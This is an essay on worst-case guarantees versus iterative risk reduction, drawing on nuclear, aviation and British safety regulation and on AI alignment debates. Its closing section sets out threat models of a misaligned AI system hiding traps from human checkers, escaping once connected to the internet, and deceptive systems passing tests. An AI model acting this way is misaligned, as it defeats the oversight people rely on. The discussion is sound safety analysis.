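# Worst-case guarantees versus iterative risk reduction in safety engineering

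## What does each approach demand?

Engineers who seek a worst-case guarantee for a dangerous technology try to show, usually before anyone uses it, that a stated harm cannot occur under any conditions within a stated range. Engineers who practise iterative risk reduction lower the probability or severity of harm in repeated steps, using the errors of each step to improve the next. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and software have used both approaches. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now disagree about which to use, because some of them expect that a sufficiently capable AI system could do so much harm that nobody could correct the mistake.

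### Hazard, risk and worst case

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. In a steam boiler, the pressurised steam is a hazard for as long as the fire is lit. The risk depends on how likely the boiler is to burst, who is standing near it, and how badly a burst would hurt them. A wall around the boiler reduces the risk without changing the hazard.

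Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place, and the ISO/IEC guide assumes that every product has some. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society. So a "safe" product can still cause harm. The guide even recommends the phrase "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", since buyers may take the word "safety" as a promise that nothing can happen to them.

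The worst case is the condition that would cause the most harm, out of all those considered. For the boiler, it might be a full fire, a blocked outlet and a jammed relief valve at once. If the boiler holds then, it also holds in every milder case, which is why a worst-case guarantee is so valuable. But someone has to decide which conditions to consider, and the guarantee doesn't cover any that the engineer leaves out, such as earthquakes.

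### The formal contrast

A worst-case guarantee requires that no harm occur under any of the conditions being considered, so a single counterexample defeats it, however rare. Iterative risk reduction instead aims to keep the probability of harm within a limit that falls with each round of work.

A system that fails under one condition in a billion does not meet a worst-case guarantee. If conditions arise at random, however, it meets a very strict limit on the probability of failure, one in a billion. Which result matters more depends on how the conditions arise. The guarantee matters more when someone, such as a burglar, might search for the condition that causes failure than when the conditions come from something like the weather.

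A guarantee, like iterative risk reduction, does not bring the risk to zero. Harm can still occur if conditions fall outside those the guarantee covers, or if the argument for the guarantee contains a mistake. The remaining risk is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events. A guarantee reduces the question of safety to those two probabilities, which may help a lot or only a little.

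Iterative risk reduction requires risk to fall fast enough that the total risk over all rounds stays small. A decrease in every round is not enough to ensure this. Suppose each round of use carries some chance of a disaster that would end the process. If that chance is 1% in the first round and halves every round after, the chance of never having the disaster is about 98%, however long the process runs. If the chance is instead one half, then one third, then one quarter and so on, it also falls every round, but the chance of surviving n rounds is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows.

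Small improvements can still matter a great deal. If each use of a system is safe with probability p, and uses are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure is p¹⁰⁰⁰. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) measures reliability in "nines", k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four.

| Safety per use | Nines | Chance of no failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
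| 99% | 2 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 5 | 99% |

Raising reliability from three nines (99.9%) to four (99.99%) adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but over 1,000 uses it makes failure improbable rather than probable. The paper argues that extra nines do not suffer steeply diminishing returns for systems that create existential risk (a risk of human extinction or something comparably final). The arithmetic supports this, at least if the risk is constant. For an ordinary product, each further nine prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before. But when the first failure would be final, the average time until it happens matters more, and each nine makes that time ten times longer.

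This all assumes that each use fails or succeeds independently. If there is a 0.1% chance that a hidden defect will ruin every use, and no other way to fail, then the chance of no failure in 1,000 uses is 99.9%, rather than the 37% it would be if each use had an independent 0.1% chance of failing. The thousandth success also adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

### Trial and error, and trial without error

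The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote the classic statement of this contrast in the study of risk. He was already making the argument days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) attacked what he took to be the new rule for technology: "No trials without guarantees against error". Proving that no harm will occur, he wrote, is extremely expensive, because one has to rule out one hypothetical after another. The steam engine would never have passed under that rule. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers make later ones safer by finding out what went wrong, so a society that permits fewer trials leaves more error uncorrected.

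Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) presents a theory of two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. It requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is and what would prevent it without making matters worse, requirements that Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, call "large, often impossibly so". Resilience means learning from error how to bounce back in better shape, and Wildavsky held that it is usually the better strategy. It requires much less foresight, but it does require general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, that people can use against problems they did not foresee. Anticipation carried to its limit is "trial without error", which corresponds to the demand for a worst-case guarantee.

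Wildavsky's book grants that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. In a review of it, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) wrote that Wildavsky wanted more resilience and less anticipation unless change is highly predictable and people also know well what to do about it. Ten years before the book, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) gave a different criterion. It said that where the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

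These tests conflict when a danger is both irrecoverable and poorly understood. The 1988 test favors resilience because the danger is poorly understood, while the 1978 test favors anticipation because the danger is irrecoverable, however little is known about it. Much of the later argument about AI concerns this kind of danger.

The difficulty goes back to Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", which holds that the stability of a whole depends on its parts taking risks. When one firm goes bankrupt, for example, the economy adapts. This works as long as the whole survives the failure of a part, but the rule gives no guidance on trials that endanger the whole. Short thought the general preference for resilience rested on assumptions "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous". Wildavsky had reasoned that since society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, the safety benefits of new things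 must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that scientists had discovered many of the "new" hazards through careful monitoring, and that governments had helped lower death rates by taking a more active preventive role than Wildavsky would have liked. I find this reply hard to rebut, because when a society uses both strategies, we cannot tell from a falling death rate which one caused the decline.

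### The dispute reaches AI

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Researchers have often treated it as a single problem with a single solution. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this the "unitary model" because the aim is to achieve safety through one extremely dependable technique. Part of the early work was mathematical. Researchers imagined a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and asked how they could prove it safe.

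In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed a different programme, called Pragmatic AI Safety. They wanted safety research to copy the habits that had made machine learning successful, by breaking a distant goal into small, measurable problems and improving on them repeatedly. They also asked researchers to avoid making AI more capable in the name of safety, and to attend to institutions and safety culture as well as algorithms. They offered the programme as a complement to existing approaches.

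Hendrycks and Woodside base their case for continual risk reduction on the premise that perfection is unattainable in the real world. People who aim for it may achieve less safety than people who try to make errors fewer and smaller. A nuclear plant that has never melted down has still had errors, but its operators stopped them from escalating. Similarly, computer security practitioners rarely look for an airtight defence and mostly try to make attacks too costly to be worthwhile. Hendrycks and Woodside also object to treating every future system as if it were infinitely capable, because this rules out partial measures before anyone has tried them.

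Hendrycks and Woodside argued that careful work can lower the probability of extinction, even though extinction itself is all or nothing. They were answering the objection that humanity has only one chance with a technology that could cause extinction, so safety must be all or nothing too. They are surely right about probability, and this means that an imperfect safety measure can still have value. Their argument gives less support to the *iterative* part of their programme, because the feedback needed to lower the probability may be missing. Disagreements about a "first critical try", the first occasion on which failure would be too severe to allow another attempt, are about whether failures in weaker systems supply that feedback.

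### Wrong to build, or certain to fail?

"We need something close to a proof before we build powerful AI" can express two different beliefs. The normative claim is that building such a system without near-proof of its safety would be wrong, given how bad extinction would be and how plausible the danger is. The empirical claim is that anyone who runs such a system without near-proof will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

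Suppose a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the benefits of going ahead are good. A developer who weighs expected outcomes should then hold back once the probability of catastrophe passes roughly one in a thousand. At a probability of 1%, the normative claim that the developer should hold back would be true by a wide margin, but the empirical claim that catastrophe is likely would be false. Evidence that catastrophe is unlikely can therefore refute the empirical claim without refuting the normative one. Inferring the normative claim from the empirical one is safer, because hardly anyone would defend going ahead if catastrophe were nearly certain.

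The argument for the empirical claim is roughly that powerful AI will change the world too much for a neutral outcome to be plausible, that most ways of getting intricate human values slightly wrong lead somewhere terrible, and that only a proof could exclude so many bad outcomes at once. This argument has much more force against a machine that perfectly pursues a goal its programmers wrote down than against systems that people can watch and correct. Those who reject the claim expect lesser failures with the same underlying causes to appear before the fatal ones, in time for developers to understand and repair them. Their opponents doubt that the early failures will resemble the late ones, because a system that pursues a fairly good substitute for what people want may behave well while it is weak and badly once it is strong enough to exploit the difference. They also worry that developers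 would fix the symptom and leave the cause in place.

The normative claim depends on other considerations, including the drawbacks of delay and who makes the decision. Powerful AI might reduce other threats to human survival, in which case we should compare the risk of building it with the risk of waiting. A researcher may fully accept the claim and still expect companies to deploy AI with less assurance than anyone would wish. That researcher's practical problem is how to lower the risk of a system that will exist regardless. In the claim's favor, a rough argument may be enough to justify leaving a machine switched off, while switching it on requires a strong one. That asymmetry seems to me the best support for the claim, and it does not depend on predicting doom.

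### Between the poles

Few people take either extreme position. The environmental engineer Poul Harremoës contrasted trial and error with prediction from known causes in *The Need to Account for Uncertainty in Public Decision Making* (2003), but presented them as opposites only "in the extreme". Wildavsky himself wrote in 1979 that the choice was a matter of balance, and that leaving everything to resilience would overload society's capacity to respond. He favored guarding in advance against the most likely and the most dangerous threats and dealing with the rest as they arose.

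The political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse found something like this balance in practice. *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) examines how the United States handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that regulators had been more sensible than they expected, having begun by assuming that regulators had botched the job. Trial and error alone had looked hopeless to them for harms that are irreversible or slow to appear. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took some twenty-five years to accumulate. They pieced together a mixed strategy from the five cases: limit the worst damage in advance, err on the side of caution, test early instead of waiting for experience, set priorities among risks, and learn from the errors that still occur. Regulators seldom applied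 all of it, and Morone and Woodhouse allowed that luck might explain part of the good record.

The ISO/IEC guide also mixes the approaches. Designers following it identify hazards, estimate the risk and reduce it, repeating these steps until the risk is tolerable. But the guide ranks inherently safe design first, which removes a hazard altogether where possible, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. A designer who replaces a flammable coolant with water as part of this iterative process has something close to a guarantee against one kind of fire.

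For AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses another intermediate form, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Developers in aviation and medical devices already have to make one. The developer carries the burden of proof, as under a demand for guarantees, but only has to show that the risk stays below a maximum set by the regulator. A safety case might rest on a mathematical proof, test results or several layers of protection, and how much assurance it gives depends on which of these it contains.

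## How have hazardous industries chosen between them?

Nuclear and aviation regulators now combine the two approaches. They set fixed requirements that a design must meet however improbable the failure, and they also estimate the probability of failure. American nuclear regulators began with something close to a worst-case guarantee, lost it in 1966, and took about thirty years to decide how far to trust calculated probabilities instead.

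### A list of accidents to survive

The first American reactor-safety committee, set up in 1947, relied on distance to protect the public. It proposed that nobody should live within 0.01 × √P miles of a reactor with a power of P kilowatts (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400*). For a 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium for weapons, the formula gave five miles. A large modern power reactor, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need more than seventeen. The formula proved unworkable even at remote Hanford, so the committee asked General Electric, which ran the site, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any.

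Designers of civilian nuclear plants relied on design basis accidents, a fixed list of events that a plant has to withstand without a major release of radiation. The list included the rupture of a large coolant pipe and the loss of outside electricity. It left out meteor strikes, which are possible but which regulators did not consider credible. Engineers made pessimistic assumptions about each listed event and added several lines of protection. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that engineers use such lists because nobody can analyse an infinite number of possible conditions, so they choose worst cases that bound them, such as the largest credible tsunami.

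A plant's worst-case guarantee covers only the events that somebody judged credible enough to put on the list. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, emergency power kept the reactors cooled after a huge earthquake, but an unusually large tsunami then knocked out that power and three cores melted.

The last line of protection in the first generation of American nuclear plants was the containment building, a strong and nearly airtight shell around the reactor. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how engineers lost confidence in it. In 1966, while reviewing plans for large reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, experts realised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. The problem became known as the "China syndrome", after a joke that the core would melt all the way to China. Alvin Weinberg, who directed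 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that until then "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero", at least for people outside the plant. Afterwards, engineers had to argue that severe accidents were possible but too improbable to make reactors unsafe.

GE wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible, and to relax containment requirements in return. Clifford Beck, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), objected that GE undervalued lines of defence that "differ in nature and in objective". The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, rejected GE's proposal but shifted its research from molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. An industry association declared that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

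The AEC's 1965 draft design rules had about two dozen criteria, one of which required containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft had seventy criteria but required only a "substantial margin" against that failure. Regulators were adding fixed requirements, especially for backup equipment, while giving up the guarantee that containment would hold.

### Putting numbers on a meltdown

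Safety now depended on a severe accident being improbable, so someone had to estimate its probability. Earlier attempts had gone badly. In 1953 GE's chief statistician at Hanford proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. GE gave up within eight months, partly because its engineers could not think of every way a reactor could fail, and partly because its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

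In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. When Brookhaven updated the study in the mid-1960s, reactors had grown, and the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC again looked for probabilities. One estimate, from limited operating experience, showed only that a major accident would happen no more often than once every 500 reactor-years, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another, which mixed data with judgement, gave between one in 10⁸ and one in 10¹⁶ per year. The AEC's staff found these numbers useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

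Bell Labs devised a better tool, the fault tree, for the missile programme in 1962. An engineer starts with the harm and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. The probabilities of these failures roughly add if any one of them is enough to cause the harm, and multiply if all of them must happen and they are independent.

Suppose a plant loses cooling only if its main pump and its backup pump both fail. The main pump fails once in ten years. The backup fails to start 1% of the time because of its motor and another 1% because of its power supply, so it fails about one time in fifty. The plant then loses cooling about once in 500 years. But if the two pumps share a power supply, a single fault can stop both, and the plant may lose cooling much more often.

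In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a way to judge the results. He thought it arbitrary to divide accidents into credible ones, which a plant had to survive, and incredible ones, which designers could ignore. He proposed plotting the probability of every possible accident against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. A plant was acceptable if its accidents fell below a limiting curve. A curve based only on average harm would have allowed an accident ten times as large to be one tenth as likely. Farmer required large accidents to be rarer than that because he believed the public feared one large accident more than many small ones.

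### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to estimate the risk of an accident at American plants. The resulting Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment, an analysis of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree works forwards from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees supply the probability of each branch, and each path through the event tree ends in an outcome with its own probability.

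The AEC's leaders hoped the study would reassure the public, and approved its full scope in 1973 after Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million. The team's draft of August 1974 put the overall probability of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, about sixty times higher than the one in a million that regulators had long assumed. It also predicted that most meltdowns would do less harm than people feared. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and faults that disabled several systems at once. The large pipe break that had dominated the list of design basis accidents contributed less.

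Designing for the worst case does not always protect against milder accidents. It works for a boiler, because one that withstands the highest pressure also withstands lower ones. But a reactor that survives a large leak may not survive a small one, and engineers had prepared for the largest leak without covering all the smaller ones. After a large leak, the pressure falls quickly, and pumps that move a lot of water at low pressure can flood the core. After a small leak, the pressure stays high, so the plant needs different pumps and usually more help from its operators.

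The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, against one in 4,000 for a car accident. It said the nuclear probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way. Critics objected to comparing well-measured risks with calculated ones, and in 1977 the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

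Lewis's group praised the method but criticised much of the execution. The study had examined only two reactors, assumed optimistic evacuations, and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had no reason to think the risk itself was overstated or understated, but was sure that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". Science Applications, Inc., an industry contractor, partly disagreed. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average risk was probably too high by a factor of 12, but also concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

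In its statement of 18 January 1979, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. The same statement supported wider use of probabilistic methods, although newspapers reported it as a repudiation. The NRC's staff could not base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's numbers. They could use probabilistic methods to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not to estimate absolute probabilities without adequate data. This distinction was sensible because an omission that affects two designs equally does little harm to a comparison between them but can ruin an estimate of either one's risk.

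Ten weeks later, at Three Mile Island, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and backup pumps failed to deliver water. A relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped through the valve, the operators shut off pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had not predicted this exact sequence and had studied a different reactor design. But they had identified small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk, and predicted that the containment could limit the harm from a damaged core.

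The accident revived interest in probabilistic risk assessment. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* recalls that official inquiries called for more of it, and that by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important in licensing, writing rules and setting research priorities. A larger study in 1990, with fifteen more years of data, found plants somewhat safer than Rasmussen's team had. In 1995 the NRC kept its fixed requirements in force but adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach".

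The study was valuable because it showed engineers where to look for risks, but Three Mile Island did not confirm its estimate of one meltdown in 17,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years by 1979, so at that rate the chance of a meltdown by then was below 6%. One event is weak evidence about a rate, but it does not suggest that the study had exaggerated the danger.

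### One in 1,000 or one in 400 trillion

When fault trees were still new, regulators and manufacturers were arguing about the risk that a reactor would fail to shut down. Ordinary disturbances, such as a loss of feedwater, happen at most plants every year, and the control rods should then drop into the core automatically to shut the reactor down. In 1969 the consultant E. P. Epler estimated that this would fail about once in a thousand attempts. With 1,000 reactors operating, such a failure could happen every year.

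GE put the figure at 2.4 in 10¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense". For the same kind of equipment, other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 10,000 and one in 100, which are about 40 billion to 4 trillion times higher than GE's.

GE's number could not have come from operating records, because a reactor that shut down once a day would need about a trillion years to make 400 trillion attempts. Such a number can only come from a model, typically one that multiplies the failure probabilities of separate parts. Five parts that each fail one time in a thousand would all fail together one time in 10¹⁵, if they fail independently. Epler's estimate included the possibility that a fire or a manufacturing defect could disable all the parts at once. A manufacturing defect had already disabled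 the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

So a calculated risk covers only the failures the analyst included. Suppose there is a 1% chance that GE's analysts missed something important, and that the shutdown system would then fail one time in a thousand. The probability of failure would be at least one in 100,000, about 4 billion times GE's figure, however careful the rest of the calculation was. Once a calculated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the analysis matters more than the result. As the previous section showed, the same is true of a proof.

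On 22 and 25 February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, both circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stayed closed each time, because poor maintenance had left the same part badly worn. The operators shut the reactor down by hand. According to an NRC analysis, nobody discovered the first failure until after the second. Salem had a Westinghouse reactor, so the failures did not test GE's figure directly, but all four American manufacturers had argued that such a failure was not credible.

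After Salem, the NRC's staff estimated that shutdown systems failed about twice in 10,000 attempts, with large uncertainty. The NRC then required plants to install extra equipment that worked independently of the normal shutdown system. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) names uncertainty about reliability as a major factor in that decision. The regulators could not establish the probability of failure, so they imposed a fixed requirement that would help whatever the probability was.

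They also reduced how often a shutdown had to work. Automatic shutdowns fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to 0.5 from 1997, which by itself cut the expected number of failures by a factor of eight. No shutdown system had failed completely since the 1984 rule, but the NRC's estimates of the failure rate still ranged from 1.8 to 57 in a million, because failures this rare take many years of operation to measure.

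### Aviation's graded requirements

In aviation, the permitted probability of a failure depends on its severity. The Federal Aviation Administration's rule for large aircraft gives these probabilities in words, which engineers conventionally translate into rates per flight hour.

| Effect of the failure | Requirement | Usual figure per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: much less safety margin, or much more work for the crew | Remote | At most 1 in 100,000 |
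| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | At most 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | At most 1 in a billion |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one in a billion figure comes from a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion. Nuclear regulators did similar arithmetic during the shutdown dispute, when they informally set a limit of one in a million for a major accident and one in 10 million for any single scenario. In both industries, the division depends on how many scenarios the engineers have thought of.

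Under the ban on single failures, a design in which one sensor could bring down an aircraft is unacceptable even if the manufacturer calculates that the sensor will fail less than once in a billion hours. This protects passengers against the kind of confidence that GE had in its shutdown systems, but only if engineers notice that a single sensor could cause a crash. Before the two fatal 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Boeing had not properly addressed what a single faulty sensor could make the flight-control software do.

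Bloomfield and Rushby regard those crashes as an extreme example of a general pattern. They trace the failures in modern aircraft accidents to safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and report that none of these accidents came from failing to build the system to its requirements. Regulators therefore keep revising the rules in response to accidents. One stated purpose of the FAA's updated criteria in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) was to reduce risks already seen in service.

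### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers have an open-ended duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety engineers usually express as keeping it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The standard interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may leave the risk in place only if these would be grossly disproportionate to it.

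Britain's Health and Safety Executive set limits around this duty in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below about one in a million, inspectors usually ask for nothing more. Between these levels, the employer must keep looking for improvements.

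An aircraft manufacturer complies with the rule once it meets the required failure rates, but a British plant operator with an equally low risk may still have to fit a better valve if the valve is cheap. ALARP makes iterative risk reduction a legal duty, and the duty grows as safety equipment gets cheaper. On its own, ALARP would also excuse a serious danger that was very expensive to remove, which is why the upper limits matter. It also requires somebody to decide what preventing a death is worth, a question that Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, consider ethically unresolvable.

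### What counts as acceptable

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out acceptable risk from historical data by comparing the deaths various technologies had caused with their benefits. Later researchers found that the public's distrust of experts, among other things, made "safe enough" harder to calculate than he had supposed. The levels of risk that industries accept today vary widely.

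In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer estimates that the highest risk a well-run American refinery routinely accepts from any single source is very roughly a one in 10,000 chance of one death per year. This is close to an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. The essay gives NASA's limit for a crewed mission as a one in 270 chance of losing the crew, and puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches nearer 1%. By these figures, one mission at NASA's limit carries about as much risk as 37 years at the refinery's limit for a single source.

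Consent explains part of the difference. Astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it, while the neighbours of a refinery do not. The number of people at risk also matters. A refinery operator that accepts a one in 10,000 chance of killing one worker would not accept the same chance of poisoning a city. For a risk to everyone, the essay cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded three in a million. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% to 10% for human extinction from AI, which is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit. Their estimate covers the whole field over an indefinite period, so it can't be compared directly with a yearly risk from one plant.

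### Design out the hazard, or rely on people?

No list of accidents or fault tree covers everything, so engineers must also decide how much to rely on the people who run the system. Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, wants engineers to eliminate hazards or control them through design. In her view, an accident shows that the design left a hazard uncontrolled, and a system that needs its operators to improvise is already dangerous. Resilience engineers, who study how people keep complex systems working, reply that every design is incomplete. They argue that operators fill the gaps every day, usually successfully, and that investigators notice this improvisation only when something goes wrong.

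The two sides disagree mainly about how well engineers can predict a complex system's behaviour. Leaving hazards to the operators is negligent if engineers can foresee nearly all of that behaviour, but if they cannot, a design that prevents operators from adapting removes the only protection against surprises.

Ale and colleagues concede that strict compliance is often unworkable, since work slows to a crawl when employees protest by following every rule to the letter. But they cite the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife as a case where everyday coping was fatal. Aircraft had diverted to a small airport, the pilots in a crew differed greatly in experience, controllers had limited English, and crews were taking off in poor visibility. People in aviation treated each of these conditions as routine.

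Their main objection is that trial and correction needs an error to learn from, and the first error may kill people. Society can rebuild a bridge after it collapses, so in one sense society is resilient to the collapse, but the people on the bridge are not. Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice had the same problem, and calling a system resilient does not settle whose loss is acceptable.

Ale and colleagues suggest learning from smaller deviations before they combine into an accident. British railways, for example, have extensive data on train movements, which researchers can use to find out why trains pass stop signals. Records of normal operation matter as much as records of failure, because investigators who study only crashes cannot tell whether a deviation is more common before a crash than on an ordinary day.

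Both sides can find support in the nuclear record. At Three Mile Island the operators made the accident worse, though a misleading control panel contributed to their mistakes. Operators at Salem prevented an accident by shutting the reactor down within about 30 seconds of the second failure, but they had more time to act because the reactor was at low power. The NRC's staff held that a safety analysis should not count on operators during the first ten minutes of an accident.

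The operators at Salem succeeded partly because the manual switch used a different coil from the one that had failed. After the two failures, engineers rewired the system so that the automatic signal would also use the manual switch's coil.

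## When is it right to assume the worst?

Nuclear and aviation regulators assumed the worst mainly when they could not trust a calculated probability. But even an accurate probability of failure can mislead when an opponent is looking for weak points, unlike when a worn circuit breaker fails at a moment nobody chose for the harm it would do. Burglars and hackers look for weak points, and a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might do so too.

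### Two rules for choosing

Minimax and minimising expected loss are two rules for choosing between risky options. Someone who follows minimax picks the option whose greatest possible loss is smallest. Someone who minimises expected loss multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the smallest total.

Suppose a bank can run either a light or a strict check on payment orders. The strict check delays honest customers, so it costs more on a normal day, but it limits the damage from a forged order. In the past, forgeries have arrived on one day in 1,000.

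| Check | Loss on a day without a forgery | Loss on a day with a forgery | Greatest loss | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $1,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,499 |
| Strict | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,010 |

The bank would choose the strict check under minimax and the light check under expected loss. The strict check has the lower expected loss only if forgeries arrive on more than about one day in 54.

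However, criminals who learn about the light check may send a forgery every day. The expected loss is then $500,000 with the light check and $20,000 with the strict one, so the bank should choose the strict check under either rule. The two rules always agree when an opponent can choose the conditions and wants to maximize the loss. When nobody is choosing the conditions, minimax can be wasteful, and in this example it costs the bank about $8,500 a day.

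Minimax also depends heavily on which conditions the bank considers. If the bank adds a war that would cost it $1 million whichever check it used, both options have the same greatest loss, and minimax gives no reason to prefer either.

### One input in a million

Suppose one in every million possible inputs makes a program do something harmful. The chance of hitting a harmful input at least once in N random tries is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ. A user who sends 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 0.1% chance of hitting one. An attacker who sends three million random requests has a 95% chance, and sending them takes three and a half days at ten requests a second. Rare failures matter even without an attacker if enough people use the program. A billion random requests a day would cause about 1,000 harmful results.

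Few attackers search at random. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, and a thief who can only pull the handle may have to try them all. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most ten tries per dial, or sixty in total. A seventh dial would make a lucky guess ten times less likely, but it would add at most ten tries for this thief. Software attackers get similar feedback whenever a program's responses show that they are getting closer.

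An extra "nine" of reliability cuts random failures by a factor of ten but may barely slow a deliberate search for inputs that cause failure. Someone who quotes a low failure rate should also explain where the inputs come from.

### Separate reasons for pessimism

People assume the worst for other reasons too. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris listed six reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) and argued that people often confuse them.

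Assuming the worst is most justified when an opponent is optimising against you. Shlegeris imagined ten smart people checking a misaligned AI system's proposed actions for hidden traps. The system would probably think of a trap that they missed. Even if only a tiny fraction of its possible actions are disastrous, the system is looking for that fraction. Blocking some of its strategies achieves little if others remain. This reasoning fails only if no disastrous action exists or the opponent can't find one. It also doesn't require the opponent to have far-fetched abilities. Shlegeris doubted that an AI system would use new physics to escape from an isolated computer during training, since it could wait for its developers to connect it to the internet.

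Sometimes most of the available options are bad, even though nobody is selecting for bad ones. Developers usually train AI systems by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had argued that this process has more paths to deceptive systems than to robustly aligned ones. If they are right, a bad result is likely, but that depends on the proportions. If half of the systems that training might produce were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, because gradient descent "isn't trying to kill you". Shlegeris admitted that he had confused this argument with the argument about opponents until shortly before he wrote.

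Suppose one training run in ten produces a misaligned system. A method that lowers this to one in a hundred removes 90% of the risk, although misaligned systems remain possible. But once a developer is running a misaligned system, blocking nine of its ten escape routes may remove almost none of the risk, because the system can use the tenth. The two situations are harder to separate when developers repeatedly train against a test for bad behaviour, because gradient descent keeps whatever passes the test, including any system whose faults the test cannot detect.

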